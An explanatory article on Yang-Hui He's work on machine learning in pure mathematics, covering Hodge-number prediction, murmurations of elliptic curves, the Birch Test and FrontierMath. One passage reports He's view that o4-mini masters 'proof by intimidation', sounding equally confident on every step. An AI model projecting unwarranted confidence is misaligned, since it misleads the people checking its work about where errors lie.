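# Yang-Hui He's lectures and interviews on the "AI mathematician"

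## From string theory to machine learning: the experiments behind the talks, 2017–2022

Yang-Hui He is a mathematical physicist at the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences and at Merton College, Oxford. Since 2023 he has given a talk around the world called "The AI Mathematician", his name for an AI that helps to do mathematics and, in the extreme case, proposes and proves new statements by itself. People take his forecasts seriously largely because he began feeding data from pure mathematics into learning programs in 2017, when very few others did. About 100 papers followed, by his own count in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026). In 2022 he and three others found murmurations, a pattern in number theory that specialists are still trying to explain.

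### Conjectures, proofs and neural networks

A conjecture is a precise mathematical statement that people believe but have not proved. A proof is a chain of logical steps from agreed starting points, called axioms, to the statement. It covers every case at once, which no amount of checking can do. For example, every odd prime leaves a remainder of 1 or 3 when divided by 4. In a running count, the primes with remainder 1 first outnumber those with remainder 3 at 26,861. Someone who stopped counting at 20,000 would have had strong evidence for the false claim that this never happens.

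A neural network is a program that learns from examples to predict an output from an input. Its basic unit multiplies each input number by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. Each layer of units passes its outputs to the next. Each training example pairs an input with its correct output, called a label. Training starts with random weights, compares the network's outputs with the labels, and adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce the error. Researchers then test the network on examples that were not used in training. In a warm-up exercise in Yang-Hui He's *Deep-Learning the Landscape* (2017), a network trained on only 100 handwritten digits correctly identified 808 of 1,000 new ones without being given any rules for telling digits apart.

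### Calabi-Yau spaces as pictures

String theory needs ten dimensions. Four are the familiar ones of space and time, and the other six must be curled up too small to notice. Calabi-Yau spaces are candidate shapes for those six, and physicists and mathematicians have compiled huge catalogues of them since the 1980s. Yang-Hui He spent much of his early career searching these catalogues for a space that would yield a universe like ours. In 2017, when his infant son and young daughter were keeping him awake at night, he took online tutorials in machine learning. He got as far as the standard beginner's exercise, training a program to recognize handwritten digits, and then tried replacing the digits with Calabi-Yau data. Other string theorists were independently trying similar things that year.

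The catalogue he used most prominently holds 7,890 entries. Each describes a space as the common solutions of several polynomial equations, and a matrix (a rectangular table of numbers) records the degrees of those equations. The numbers run from 0 to 5, and no matrix has more than 12 rows or 15 columns. He padded the smaller matrices with zeros and gave each number a colour, so that every space became a picture of 12 by 15 pixels.

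The label was a Hodge number. A Calabi-Yau space of this kind has two that matter, which roughly count the independent ways to vary its size and its shape. Finding them takes a long calculation in algebraic geometry, which Yang-Hui He calls a rite of passage for beginning PhD students. His standard example has the Hodge numbers 8 and 22. His slides for *AI-assisted Theoretical Discovery* (2026) show two arrows from the matrix to 22, one through the textbook method and the other through machine learning. The original run on this catalogue predicted the other Hodge number, which is 8 in this example.

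The network was small, and training it on the whole catalogue took about eight minutes with the software of the time. It then got all but 7 of the 7,890 spaces right, or 99.91%, but this shows only that it could learn answers it had seen. A more informative run trained the network on 4,000 random spaces. Checked against the full catalogue, this network made 184 errors, an accuracy of 97.7%. The check included the 4,000 training examples, which inflates the figure, but even if every error was among the 3,890 new spaces, the network got more than 95% of those right. His later review, *Machine-Learning Mathematical Structures* (2021), gives a lower accuracy of about 90% for simple methods on this task. *Inception Neural Network for Complete Intersection Calabi-Yau 3-folds* (2020) reports close to 100% accuracy for a better network design trained on 30% of the data.

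Calling the matrix a picture was partly a figure of speech. The 2017 network learned from labelled examples, as digit-reading programs do, but it did not use the techniques that image-recognition programs apply to neighbouring pixels. It did just as well when the matrix was entered as one long row of numbers.

The network produced Hodge numbers without a formula or a theorem to explain why a shortcut should exist. The geometer Shing-Tung Yau, whose proof gave Calabi-Yau spaces a rigorous basis, objected that "there are no theorems in machine-learning". Yang-Hui He quoted the remark in his textbook, *The Calabi-Yau Landscape* (2018), and now says just as bluntly that "an oracle is not mathematics".

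The 2017 paper also includes a test that was meant to fail. The same kind of network, trained to predict the first 5,000 primes from their positions in the list, got only 5 right. Yang-Hui He's rough explanation was that calculations in algebraic geometry come down to manipulating matrices, as neural networks do internally, whereas number theory rests on the primes, whose pattern is elusive. The textbook repeated the warning that number theory would probably not suit these methods, but his best-known discovery came from number theory four years later.

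### Guessing the next term

Mathematical data, such as a table of primes, has no measurement error, unlike most of what neural networks learn from. Images of handwritten digits, for example, may be smudged or ambiguous. The physicist Michael Douglas calls error-free mathematical data "Platonic data", and Yang-Hui He has adopted the term. About a terabyte of this data is free online, covering finite groups, knots, elliptic curves and much else.

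Exact patterns are not always learnable, though, and Yang-Hui He shows audiences how much the difficulty varies with three sequences of 0s and 1s. The terms of each sequence answer a yes-or-no question about successive numbers. A program is given a window of 100 consecutive terms and has to predict the next. Sliding the window along one term at a time produces as many labelled examples as needed, and he uses 50,000. He reports that most standard methods score about the same.

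| Question | First terms | Precision | Matthews correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the number a multiple of 3? | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Is the odd number prime? (from 3 upwards) | 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Does the number have an even count of prime factors? | 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.001 |

Precision here means the share of predictions that are correct, which can mislead on its own. Only about a fifth of the odd numbers below 100,000 are prime, so a program that always answered "not prime" would be right about four times in five without learning anything. He therefore first discards non-primes until primes and non-primes are about equally common, and also reports a second measure.

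The Matthews correlation compares the right and wrong answers of both kinds. Write $TP$ and $TN$ for the correct yeses and noes, and $FP$ and $FN$ for the wrong ones:

$$\phi=\frac{TP\cdot TN-FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

$\phi$ is 1 for a perfect record and 0 for answers unrelated to the truth. If a program classifies 100 primes and 100 non-primes and gets 80 of each right, its share of correct answers is 0.8 and its $\phi$ is (80 × 80 − 20 × 20) / 10,000, or 0.6. These are the two scores in the middle row.

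Yang-Hui He's review *A Triumvirate of AI Driven Theoretical Discovery* (2024) suggests that the program that scored 0.8 for primes may be rediscovering some version of the sieve of Eratosthenes, the ancient method of crossing out multiples. Every third odd number is a multiple of 3 and every fifth is a multiple of 5, so a window of 100 terms is enough to work out whether the next term is a multiple of either. Crossing out only those multiples, on a balanced sample of odd numbers up to 100,000, would score about 0.79 and 0.64. The program did learn something, but its score is not evidence of a new pattern in the primes.

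The third sequence counts prime factors with repetition, so 8 (2 × 2 × 2) has three and gets a 0. Even and odd counts turn up about equally often. Coin flips would therefore also score 0.5, and a correlation of 0.001 means that the program's guesses were essentially unrelated to the answers. In the 2024 review, Yang-Hui He added that an algorithm that did better than chance might open a new approach to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture, then unproved, about how the primes are distributed.

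### Murmurations

The 2022 discovery began with a classifier that worked better than expected. The discovery concerned elliptic curves, which are cubic equations in two unknowns, and how many solutions they have in fractions. The curve $y^2+y=x^3+x^2+x$ has just two, while the similar-looking $y^2+y=x^3-x$ has infinitely many. Each curve has a whole number called its rank, which is 0 when the number of solutions is finite and positive when it is infinite. Nobody has a proven method that computes the rank of every curve.

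Counting solutions modulo a prime $p$, which means keeping only remainders on division by $p$, is much easier. For $p=11$, the second curve has 16 solutions. Number theorists add one more "at infinity" and subtract the total from $p+1$, which gives 12 − 17 = −5. They call this number $a_p$, and each curve has one for every prime.

Yang-Hui He, Kyu-Hwan Lee and Thomas Oliver had already shown that logistic regression, a simple learning method, could distinguish curves of rank 0 from curves of rank 1 by their lists with more than 97% accuracy. Several experts pointed out that the method might only be detecting parity, since rank 0 is even, rank 1 is odd, and a known quantity, the root number, indicates the parity. The three therefore worked with Alexey Pozdnyakov to test rank 0 against rank 2, which are both even. *Murmurations of Elliptic Curves* (2022) reports a score of 0.996 on 20,000 curves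 of each rank, so the method was using something in the lists other than parity.

To find it they used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the $a_p$ that varies most across the curves, without using their ranks. On a broad sample of 36,000 curves, the ranks separated, with some overlap between 0 and 1. The team then dropped rank 2 and narrowed the sample to 8,600 curves of similar conductor, a whole number that measures a curve's complexity. When plotted prime by prime, the weights for this sample formed a smooth, fading wave.

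The last step was very simple. For each of the first 1,000 primes, they averaged $a_p$ over 4,328 curves of rank 0 and, separately, over 5,194 curves of rank 1, all with conductor between 7,500 and 10,000. "We are literally averaging", as *Mathematical Data Science* (2025) puts it. The two sets of averages oscillated in waves that grew longer and taller, and each nearly mirrored the other. The plotted dots look like a flock of starlings, hence the name "murmurations".

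For a smaller sample, curves with conductor between 200 and 400, *Murmurations* (He, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an average $a_p$ at $p=13$ of 0.77 for even ranks and −2.26 for odd ones. At $p=53$ the signs are reversed, at −1.48 and 1.51. Number theorists expected curves of higher rank to have more solutions modulo primes, and so their average $a_p$ to stay negative rather than rise back above zero. Stranger still, when the team moved to a range of larger conductors and rescaled the plot to match, the peaks appeared in the same places, although the two samples had no curves in common.

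Machine learning contributed a classifier whose success needed explaining and a set of weights with a wave-like pattern. The researchers chose to describe curves by their $a_p$, narrowed the sample, examined how the method worked and thought of averaging. The four write that more elaborate tools also pick up the signal but mostly obscure it with quantities that number theorists already knew. Experts at a 2023 workshop remarked that the data of the 1950s would have been enough to find murmurations, so AI was not strictly necessary. But specialists had studied the databases for years and missed the pattern.

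The murmuration pattern has also been hard to explain. According to *BSD Invariants and Murmurations of Elliptic Curves* (2026), Nina Zubrilina proved that similar averages converge for a family of modular forms in which elliptic curves are only a thin subset. Will Sawin and Andrew Sutherland have a conjecture for elliptic curves sorted differently. *Murmurations and ratios conjectures* (2024) reports that, two years later, there was still no theorem or even a heuristic prediction for the original experiment.

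### Gauss, Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer

Yang-Hui He concluded that finding patterns in exact data can suggest conjectures, and that mathematicians have often worked this way. He calls this top-down mathematics, as opposed to building up from axioms. His favourite precedent is Carl Friedrich Gauss, whose brain he likes to call the best neural network of the nineteenth century. As a teenager in the 1790s, Gauss studied tables of primes and guessed that the number of primes up to $x$ is approximately $x/\ln x$. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and the formula gives about 72,400; the ratio approaches 1 as $x$ grows. Adrien-Marie Legendre arrived at an approximation independently. A proof came only in 1896, because it needed complex analysis, which did not exist when Gauss made his guess.

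The second precedent already involved a computer, which Bryan Birch and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer used in Cambridge around 1960 to compare the ranks of elliptic curves with their solution counts modulo primes. The plots led them to the conjecture that bears their names. A curve's L-function combines all of its $a_p$ into a single function, and they conjectured that the rank equals the number of times this function vanishes at $s=1$ (the order of the zero). The Clay Mathematics Institute made the conjecture one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000.

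He and colleagues argue that if Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer had never made their conjecture, the logistic regression would probably have led someone to it, since its learned weights come close to the sum that the conjecture describes. That is easier to say in hindsight, because someone would still have had to choose to predict the rank from the $a_p$, and Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer had made much the same choice before they plotted anything. Exact data can also have a conjecture built into them. *BSD Invariants and Murmurations of Elliptic Curves* quotes an earlier study in which a fit recovered a relation predicted by Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer. The earlier researchers did not count this as evidence, because the database had used the conjectured formula to compute one of its columns.

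## The "AI Mathematician" talk and the Birch Test, 2023–2024

Yang-Hui He gave *The AI Mathematician, Part I* as a ninety-minute seminar at the Isaac Newton Institute in Cambridge on 15 September 2023. He said AI could approach mathematics by proving theorems, formulating conjectures and processing language. He used almost the same abstract for *The AI mathematician* at the University of Greenwich on 24 January 2024. Later that year he gave talks titled *The AI Mathematician* at a conference on mathematical software at Durham and, in November, at Hertfordshire. The written version, *AI-driven research in pure mathematics and theoretical physics*, appeared in *Nature Reviews Physics* in 2024.

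By then the three approaches were called bottom-up, top-down and meta-mathematics. In Durham and Hertfordshire, he marked his slides on proof and on language "won't say much" and spent most of the talk on top-down mathematics, which included his own experiments. Over the next two years, work on proof and language advanced faster than top-down mathematics.

### Bottom-up: proofs that a computer checks

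Bottom-up mathematics means building proofs up from axioms. Proofs written for people skip most of the logical steps. In Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, for example, one supposes that there are finitely many, multiplies them all together and adds 1. Some prime divides the result. That prime also divides the product, so it must divide the difference, which is 1, but no prime divides 1. This argument assumes without proof that every whole number above 1 has a prime divisor, and that a number dividing two others divides their difference.

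Lean, a programming language that Leonardo de Moura launched in 2013, does not allow such gaps. The author has to prove each of these facts or cite it from Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean. If the code compiles, the proof is correct, provided that the definitions and the statement mean what the author intended, which a person still has to check. An author who has not yet proved a step can type "sorry" and continue, and Lean will flag the gap.

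People built Mathlib largely by hand. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London recruited a couple of hundred undergraduates a year to type in the standard curriculum, and they finished in 2023. In Yang-Hui He's account, the project that won over research mathematicians was the definition of perfectoid spaces that Buzzard, Johan Commelin and Patrick Massot wrote in Lean in 2019. Peter Scholze won a Fields Medal for his work on these spaces, so Lean could evidently handle more than textbook material. In 2024 Buzzard began formalizing the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, assuming results known by about the 1980s.

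For an AI, Lean turns proving into something like a board game. The position is whatever remains to be proved, a move is a logical step, and the compiler checks whether each move is legal and whether the game is won. A program can therefore practise without a human teacher. AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind presented in 2024, learned this way.

In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms that is strong enough for arithmetic, and that a machine could list, leaves some statements neither provable nor refutable. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed later in the 1930s that no single procedure can tell, for every statement, whether it has a proof. Yang-Hui He answers the objection that these results rule out an AI mathematician by quoting his colleague Minhyong Kim: "The practicing mathematician hardly ever worries about Gödel." The theorems rule out only a machine that settles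 every question. A great many interesting statements do have proofs, and a person reasoning from the same axioms faces the same limit. The practical obstacle is the size of the search. With only ten plausible moves at each step, a proof of fifty steps is one path among $10^{50}$.

Yang-Hui He judged in 2024 that Mathlib was far from covering contemporary mathematics. On the advice of Buzzard and the computer scientist James Davenport, he added that AI that could choose a proof strategy was still some way off. He suggested the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof is about 10,000 pages long, as the next project after Fermat, and he expected the work to take years.

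### Top-down: finding the question

A policy maker at an AI safety conference joked to Yang-Hui He that mathematicians were high on the list of jobs to be replaced. He concluded that she pictured a mathematician as a machine for deriving sentences from axioms. In the 2024 preprint of his review, he replies that mathematicians mostly work the other way round, experimenting until something sensible comes out and only then writing down definitions, theorems and proofs in the official order. Newton and Euler, for example, used calculus long before anyone had made it rigorous.

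Mathematicians have to choose what to prove before they can look for a proof, and he thought AI had its one sure advantage over people at this stage, in detecting patterns. His main example was murmurations. The Hertfordshire slides also describe a failure that preceded their discovery. In 2019 he, Laura Alessandretti and Andrea Baronchelli represented each elliptic curve in their machine-learning programs by the coefficients of its equation. He writes that this was "useless" for predicting any of the quantities in the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture. The predictions began to work after Kyu-Hwan Lee and Thomas Oliver proposed using the counts of solutions modulo primes, a choice that required a number theorist's knowledge.

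### Meta-mathematics: reading the literature

The third direction treats mathematics as a body of text. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, and chatbots such as ChatGPT are built on LLMs. Yang-Hui He had tried a forerunner in 2018, when he, Vishnu Jejjala and Brent Nelson ran Word2Vec on about a million titles of physics and mathematics papers. Word2Vec assigns each word a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. Adding and subtracting these lists gave relations such as "string-theory + Calabi-Yau = M-theory + G2". Physicists would recognize this one, because G2 spaces play a similar role in M-theory to Calabi-Yau spaces in string theory. The titles could also be used to tell subfields of physics apart, but this did not work for titles from viXra, a repository of fringe papers.

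None of this required the program to do any mathematics, which is why he called the direction "meta". In 2024 he illustrated the weakness with ChatGPT, which could differentiate a function fairly reliably because it had been trained on many derivatives, but did no better than a one-in-ten guess when asked for the twentieth decimal digit of 7/11. (The decimal is 0.6363…, so the digit is 3.) He argued that more computing power would not help and that the model had to learn when to use proper mathematical software.

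Yang-Hui He's main success story, DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, already combined the two. A language model suggests extra points and lines to draw, and a conventional program searches for what follows from them. AlphaGeometry solved 53% of a set of Olympiad geometry problems, and its successor solved 84%. Yang-Hui He pointed out that the conventional search was responsible for a good part of this success.

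### The timeline in 2024

In 2026, Yang-Hui He wrote that he had considered the three directions about equally promising, with language models the least mature. The only date on his 2024 slides for machines overtaking people came from the computer scientist Christian Szegedy. In 2020, Szegedy had reasoned that since computers surpassed people at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s, they should surpass them at proving theorems by 2030. Yang-Hui He labelled this "over-optimistic" in both Durham and Hertfordshire. He has since explained that he and his colleagues took it for a joke because there were only two data points.

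The extrapolation was weak, because chess and Go have a fixed board and a short list of legal moves, while a proof may depend on a concept that nobody has defined yet. But Szegedy also had a mechanism in mind. He was an early advocate of auto-formalisation, which uses machines to translate ordinary mathematical writing into code that a proof checker can verify. If it worked, the entire literature would become training material, and theorem-proving programs could practise without limit while a proof checker judged their attempts objectively. Unlimited practice with objective feedback was much of what had made Go tractable.

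Yang-Hui He's own expectations depended on the same step. In the preprint, dated May 2024, he wrote that language models should produce new mathematics once they had a database of all contemporary mathematics to learn from, and that this was "certainly many decades in the future". The journal version keeps the condition but omits the time estimate. Decades was a reasonable guess while people were typing in the proofs. Lean code was still scarce in November 2025, when Yang-Hui He wrote in *Mathematics* (2025) that there were millions of lines of it, while reliable language models needed billions. But the estimate of decades assumed that the typing would stay slow, and in 2026 he withdrew his verdict on Szegedy.

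He was more willing to assess AI's current ability than to predict what it would be by a given year. In Hertfordshire he compared it to the twelve-year-old Terence Tao, now one of the world's leading mathematicians, because DeepMind's systems had just scored 28 points out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a silver-medal standard. He wrote in the journal that human theorists were in no danger of losing their jobs "in the foreseeable future".

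### The Birch Test

The Cambridge seminar was part of a six-month programme on black holes, number theory and quantum information that Yang-Hui He helped to organise. The participants watched a recorded lecture by Bryan Birch about his early research, including the computer experiments behind the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture. ChatGPT was widely considered to have recently passed the Turing test, which requires a machine to pass for a person in conversation. Yang-Hui He, Buzzard and others half-jokingly proposed a harder test for mathematics and named it after Birch. Yang-Hui He and the AI researcher Mikhail Burtsev presented it in *Nature* in January 2024.

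To pass the Birch Test, a discovery must be automatic, interpretable and non-trivial. It is interpretable if it is a precise statement that a mathematician could not distinguish from a human colleague's. It is non-trivial if experts find it worth working on. Yang-Hui He also writes in the slides that the discovery should make Birch happy.

The remaining condition, "automatic", has no settled wording. On his slides, from Durham through Münster (2025) to an online seminar in 2026, the discovery need only "be generated by AI". In the journal, the AI has to make it entirely by spotting patterns, "without any human intervention". Under the 2025 essay, which is stricter still, people may not choose the data, the literature or the algorithm. If a researcher picked a database and a learning method, and the program then produced a good conjecture on its own, the conjecture would meet the condition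 on the slides but not the one in the essay. Read literally, the essay's version would exclude every existing system, because somebody chose an algorithm when they built it.

### The near misses

Yang-Hui He judges his own work strictly. The 2017 networks that predicted Hodge numbers fail on interpretability because they give answers without a formula. A later experiment with Kim also fails on this criterion. A program learned to separate simple finite groups, the building blocks of all finite groups, from the rest, but the boundary it drew was too complicated to state and changed shape as He and Kim added more groups.

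DeepMind's 2021 work on knots came closer to passing the Birch Test. A knot has many invariants, numbers that stay the same however one deforms the knot. Some come from algebra and others from the geometry of the space around the knot. Alex Davies and colleagues trained a network to predict an algebraic invariant, the signature, from the geometric ones. They then measured which inputs most affected the prediction, which led them to a new relation between the algebraic and geometric invariants. Yang-Hui He judges that the result fails the test on non-triviality, because the researchers could prove it themselves.

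This reason is awkward because many important theorems were proved by the people who first proposed them. An AI that proposed a deep conjecture and proved it the same afternoon would also fail the test, even though it would be the fullest example of what he means by an AI mathematician. The stronger objection to the knot result is that it was not automatic, since people chose which quantities to compare and turned the network's output into a statement.

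By contrast, murmurations are precise and number theorists are still working on them, so in his view they were the first AI-assisted discovery to pass on non-triviality. They fail on automation because the team examined the classifier to see why it worked so well. He and colleagues credit the discovery to "an AI-human hybrid".

DeepMind's 2025 work on fluids fails the Birch Test for the same reason. Yongji Wang and colleagues used neural networks to find unstable singularities. These are solutions of fluid equations in which some quantity becomes infinite, and the slightest disturbance destroys them. According to Yang-Hui He, experts guided much of the work.

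Aristotle, a system built by the company Harmonic, had the best claim to automation. It solved problems 124 and 481 on a list of questions left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, with what Yang-Hui He called "zero intervention". He passed it on the first two conditions of the Birch Test and wrote "almost" for the third, noting that Aristotle had raised no conjecture of its own. The test is mainly about posing such questions, which Erdős had already done.

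Generating conjectures automatically is fairly easy. In the 1990s, a program called Graffiti was producing them for graph theory, the study of networks of points and lines, though Yang-Hui He does not count it as AI. Picking out the good ones is difficult. In 2024 he nevertheless thought that top-down mathematics was "on the verge of passing" and expected fully automated, non-trivial conjectures in the coming years.

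Das (2026), in *Mapping Mathematical Hardness*, tries to replace the judgement of experts with a number. Das took conjectures about twin primes (primes that differ by 2) from an automated system called HypothesiX and converted each into a list of numbers $x$, so that similar statements lie close together. The score is the distance from a cluster of well-known conjectures with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how the cluster spreads in each direction:

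$$d(x)=\sqrt{(x-\mu)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)}$$

However, resemblance is a doubtful guide to value. The twin prime conjecture is that there are infinitely many primes $p$ for which $p+2$ is also prime. Changing the 2 to a 3 barely alters the wording but makes the statement trivially false, because one of $p$ and $p+3$ is always even, so 2 and 5 are the only such pair. A useful score would have to rate these two statements very differently.

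### Can an AI mathematician be both autonomous and useful?

In a footnote to the 2025 essay, Yang-Hui He acknowledges that the Birch Test may be "unsurpassable" to some, and cites Kharen Musaelian's *On the impossibility of an AI mathematician being both autonomous and useful* (2025). If the claim in the title is true, nothing can be both automatic and non-trivial.

The most obvious way to defend such a claim is to appeal to taste. A program needs a goal, and "interesting to mathematicians" is hard to specify as one. *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system* (2026) notes that, so far, this has mainly been addressed by having experts supply intuition about the particular problem, which makes the system more useful but less independent. Without the experts, the program has to follow some standard of its own. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026)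 suggests this could lead to a separate "AI mathematics" of discoveries that the AI rates as important but that people may find dull or already know.

This trade-off is real, but it does not make passing the test impossible. People can influence a system's taste before it starts work without intervening afterwards. A doctoral student picks up a supervisor's sense of what matters, and nobody credits the student's later theorems to the supervisor. A model trained on the mathematical literature could acquire human taste in much the same way. Mathematicians can also select from the results at the end. If a program produced a million statements unaided and one of them was as good as the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, the person who picked it out would have judged the discovery without having made it. This would take a great deal of reading, and Das observes that people still have to check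 machine-made conjectures for non-triviality.

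## The lectures and interviews of 2025: AI as a colleague, and the question of what is left for people

In 2025 Yang-Hui He reached audiences outside mathematics. He went on two popular podcasts, lectured at the Royal Institution in London, sat on a panel in Heidelberg and told reporters about a weekend he had spent trying to outwit a chatbot. Many people asked him what would be left for mathematicians to do, and his answers varied.

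### Two podcasts in May

The mathematician Steven Strogatz interviewed Yang-Hui He for *How Did Geometry Create Modern Physics?*, a Quanta Magazine podcast episode released on 15 May. Yang-Hui He said that the future of mathematical discovery lay in combining human expertise with AI, and that this was already happening.

Strogatz objected that AI supplies patterns without insight. The topologist William Thurston had argued that mathematics is about one person passing understanding to another, and a program that cannot explain its results is little help with that. Yang-Hui He agreed and called this the biggest criticism of his early experiments. People had told him that a network could get a topological calculation right 99.99% of the time and still teach them nothing. He and Mikhail Burtsev had proposed the Birch Test partly in response, since it requires a discovery that people can read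 and work on. Yang-Hui He gave murmurations as an example. When the team wrote to Peter Sarnak, a leading number theorist, he replied that he had never seen a conjecture like it.

This answers Strogatz as far as conjectures go, because a reader can understand a conjecture without knowing how anyone found it. It works less well for proofs, because a machine could produce a proof that a computer accepts but from which nobody learns why the theorem is true.

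Yang-Hui He had also asked Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem, whether AI would replace mathematicians. Wiles answered that calculators had made arithmetic by hand obsolete, yet schools still teach it to small children because it shapes their minds. That is a good reason to keep mathematics in schools, but it is less comforting for researchers, since nobody is now paid to do long division. Strogatz's co-host, the physicist Janna Levin, gave a reason that applies to adults too. Levin would still want to understand the geometry of the whole universe even if a superintelligence had worked it out.

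A much longer interview, Theories of Everything's *Yang-Hui He* (2025), came out on 23 May and included a version of the "AI Mathematician" talk. He and the host, Curt Jaimungal, also discussed what academics would do if machines made discoveries faster than people.

### The weekend in Berkeley

In the middle of that month, Yang-Hui He and 29 other mathematicians travelled to Berkeley, California, as guests of Epoch AI, a non-profit that measures what AI can do. They were there to finish the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch's benchmark of unpublished mathematics problems. Epoch had asked each participant to bring a problem that required a technique from their own research. The participants then worked with colleagues in neighbouring fields to make the problems harder for o4-mini, an OpenAI language model that works through a problem at length before answering.

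According to Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI*, the mathematicians worked in groups of six for two days and found ten problems that the model could not solve. Ken Ono, a number theorist and one of the meeting's leaders, gave it what he considered a good PhD-level problem. It spent two minutes on the literature, tried a simpler version for practice, and had the correct answer after about ten minutes, which Ono called "frightening".

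Yang-Hui He said that o4-mini did what "a very, very good graduate student" would do, and more. In the Financial Times' *Can ChatGPT win a Fields Medal?* (2025), he described "a general feeling of awe" and said that nobody had felt existentially threatened. He also received $1,500 for a problem that the model could not solve. The model's literature searches impressed him most, because they found obscure papers that mattered. He recalled that in 2022 ChatGPT could not find the tenth decimal digit of 7/13, the kind of failure he had complained about in 2024. By the time of the Berkeley meeting, o4-mini was writing its own scripts and using specialist programs.

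He also worried that people would trust o4-mini too much. Besides proof by induction and proof by contradiction, he said, there is "proof by intimidation", which works because people give way to anyone who speaks with enough authority. He thought o4-mini had mastered it. A graduate student who is unsure of a step usually sounds unsure, so a supervisor knows where to look, but if a model is equally confident throughout, the supervisor has to check every line.

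The impressions of thirty experts are useful, but the setting made them more dramatic, because the mathematicians had come to defeat the model and noticed each time they failed. Ono also worked for Epoch as a freelance consultant.

### What FrontierMath measured

FrontierMath had 350 problems in 2025, with 300 in Tiers 1 to 3 and 50 in Tier 4. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes the first three tiers as ranging from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones for an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 as research-level mathematics. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, while those in Tier 4 can take weeks.

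The problems had to be new, because a model's training data might include published solutions. They also needed answers that a computer could check. Under the rules in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, a model could reason and run code for as long as its budget allowed, and then had to submit a short program that returned its answer, often a whole number. It got one point for a correct answer and none otherwise. One of the published sample problems, in its original wording, had the answer 281,718,171,540, which a model would be very unlikely to guess.

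If Epoch AI had asked for proofs, someone would have had to read them. Epoch's *FrontierMath*, which introduces a later set of unsolved problems, explains that grading written mathematics is slow, that even experts make mistakes, and that AI graders are not reliable enough for advanced material. Lean would catch errors in a formal proof, but much of the mathematics in the hardest problems was not yet in Mathlib.

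The drawback of easy grading is that a model can reach the right number without a proof, for example by working out some small cases, noticing a pattern and extrapolating. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* argues that even for human students, contests with whole-number answers reward quite different skills from contests that ask for proofs. The problems also don't test whether a model can find a good question. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* acknowledges that its evaluation reveals little about whether the model can make interesting conjectures. An AI mathematician in Yang-Hui He's full sense would both raise conjectures and prove them, and FrontierMath tested neither directly.

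OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath benchmark. Epoch AI disclosed in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and could see the solutions to all but 50. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this, and Epoch admitted that it should have told them. Critics suspected that OpenAI's models had an unfair advantage.

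The Tier 4 results that Epoch published in autumn 2025 give some evidence on this. OpenAI had the solutions to 28 of the 48 problems used for scoring, and Epoch had withheld the solutions to the other 20. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems over two runs, five of them from the 20. It therefore solved a quarter of the withheld problems and about a tenth of the others. The numbers are small, but a model that had memorised the answers would probably have done better on the 28 problems whose solutions OpenAI had.

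In his talks, Yang-Hui He cited three scores for the best models: 2% of the problems in December 2024, 10–25% of Tiers 1 to 3 in March 2025, and about 10% of Tier 4 in October 2025. The last figure is slightly low, since GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 Tier 4 problems (13%) in a single run. Tier 4 is also harder than the other two sets, so the drop from 25% to 10% does not mean that AI got worse.

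Models far exceeded all three scores in 2026, and the problems have also changed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that in June 2026 Epoch dealt with errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. A model that had solved a faulty problem correctly could have been marked wrong.

### A twelve-year-old Terence Tao

In *AI-assisted Mathematical Discovery*, a talk for a conference in Münster, Yang-Hui He (2025) rated AI in July 2025 as about equal to Terence Tao at age twelve. He based this on scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils with six problems worth seven points each. His slide lists 28 points and a silver medal for Tao, the same for DeepMind's AI in 2024, and 35 points and a gold for DeepMind's AI in 2025.

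The comparison is less exact than these scores make it look. According to the Olympiad's records, Tao scored 40 when he won silver in 1987, when gold required a perfect 42. The problems and medal boundaries change every year, so equal scores do not necessarily reflect equal ability. Yang-Hui He had also compared AI to Tao at the same age in 2024, when the AI score was seven points lower.

On the slide, he used it mainly to warn against reading too much into medals. The FrontierMath results appear directly under the Olympiad scores, introduced with "but". A twelve-year-old who wins medals has shown great talent on problems that somebody has already solved, and may or may not go on to do research, as Tao did. The slide gives no date by which AI would do the same.

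### London and Heidelberg

Yang-Hui He lectured at the Royal Institution on 15 September 2025. Hackaday's *Yang-Hui He Presents To The Royal Institution About AI And Mathematics* reports that he finished by asking whether AI had solved any major open conjecture (no), whether it was beginning to help mathematical discovery (yes), and whether it had changed his daily research (yes and no).

The same week, he joined a panel at the Heidelberg Laureate Forum, where about 200 young mathematicians and computer scientists meet winners of the main prizes in their fields. The day before, three prizewinners had told the young researchers that AI would surpass human knowledge and that this would affect mathematics first. Some of the young mathematicians were wondering whether they would have jobs in five or ten years.

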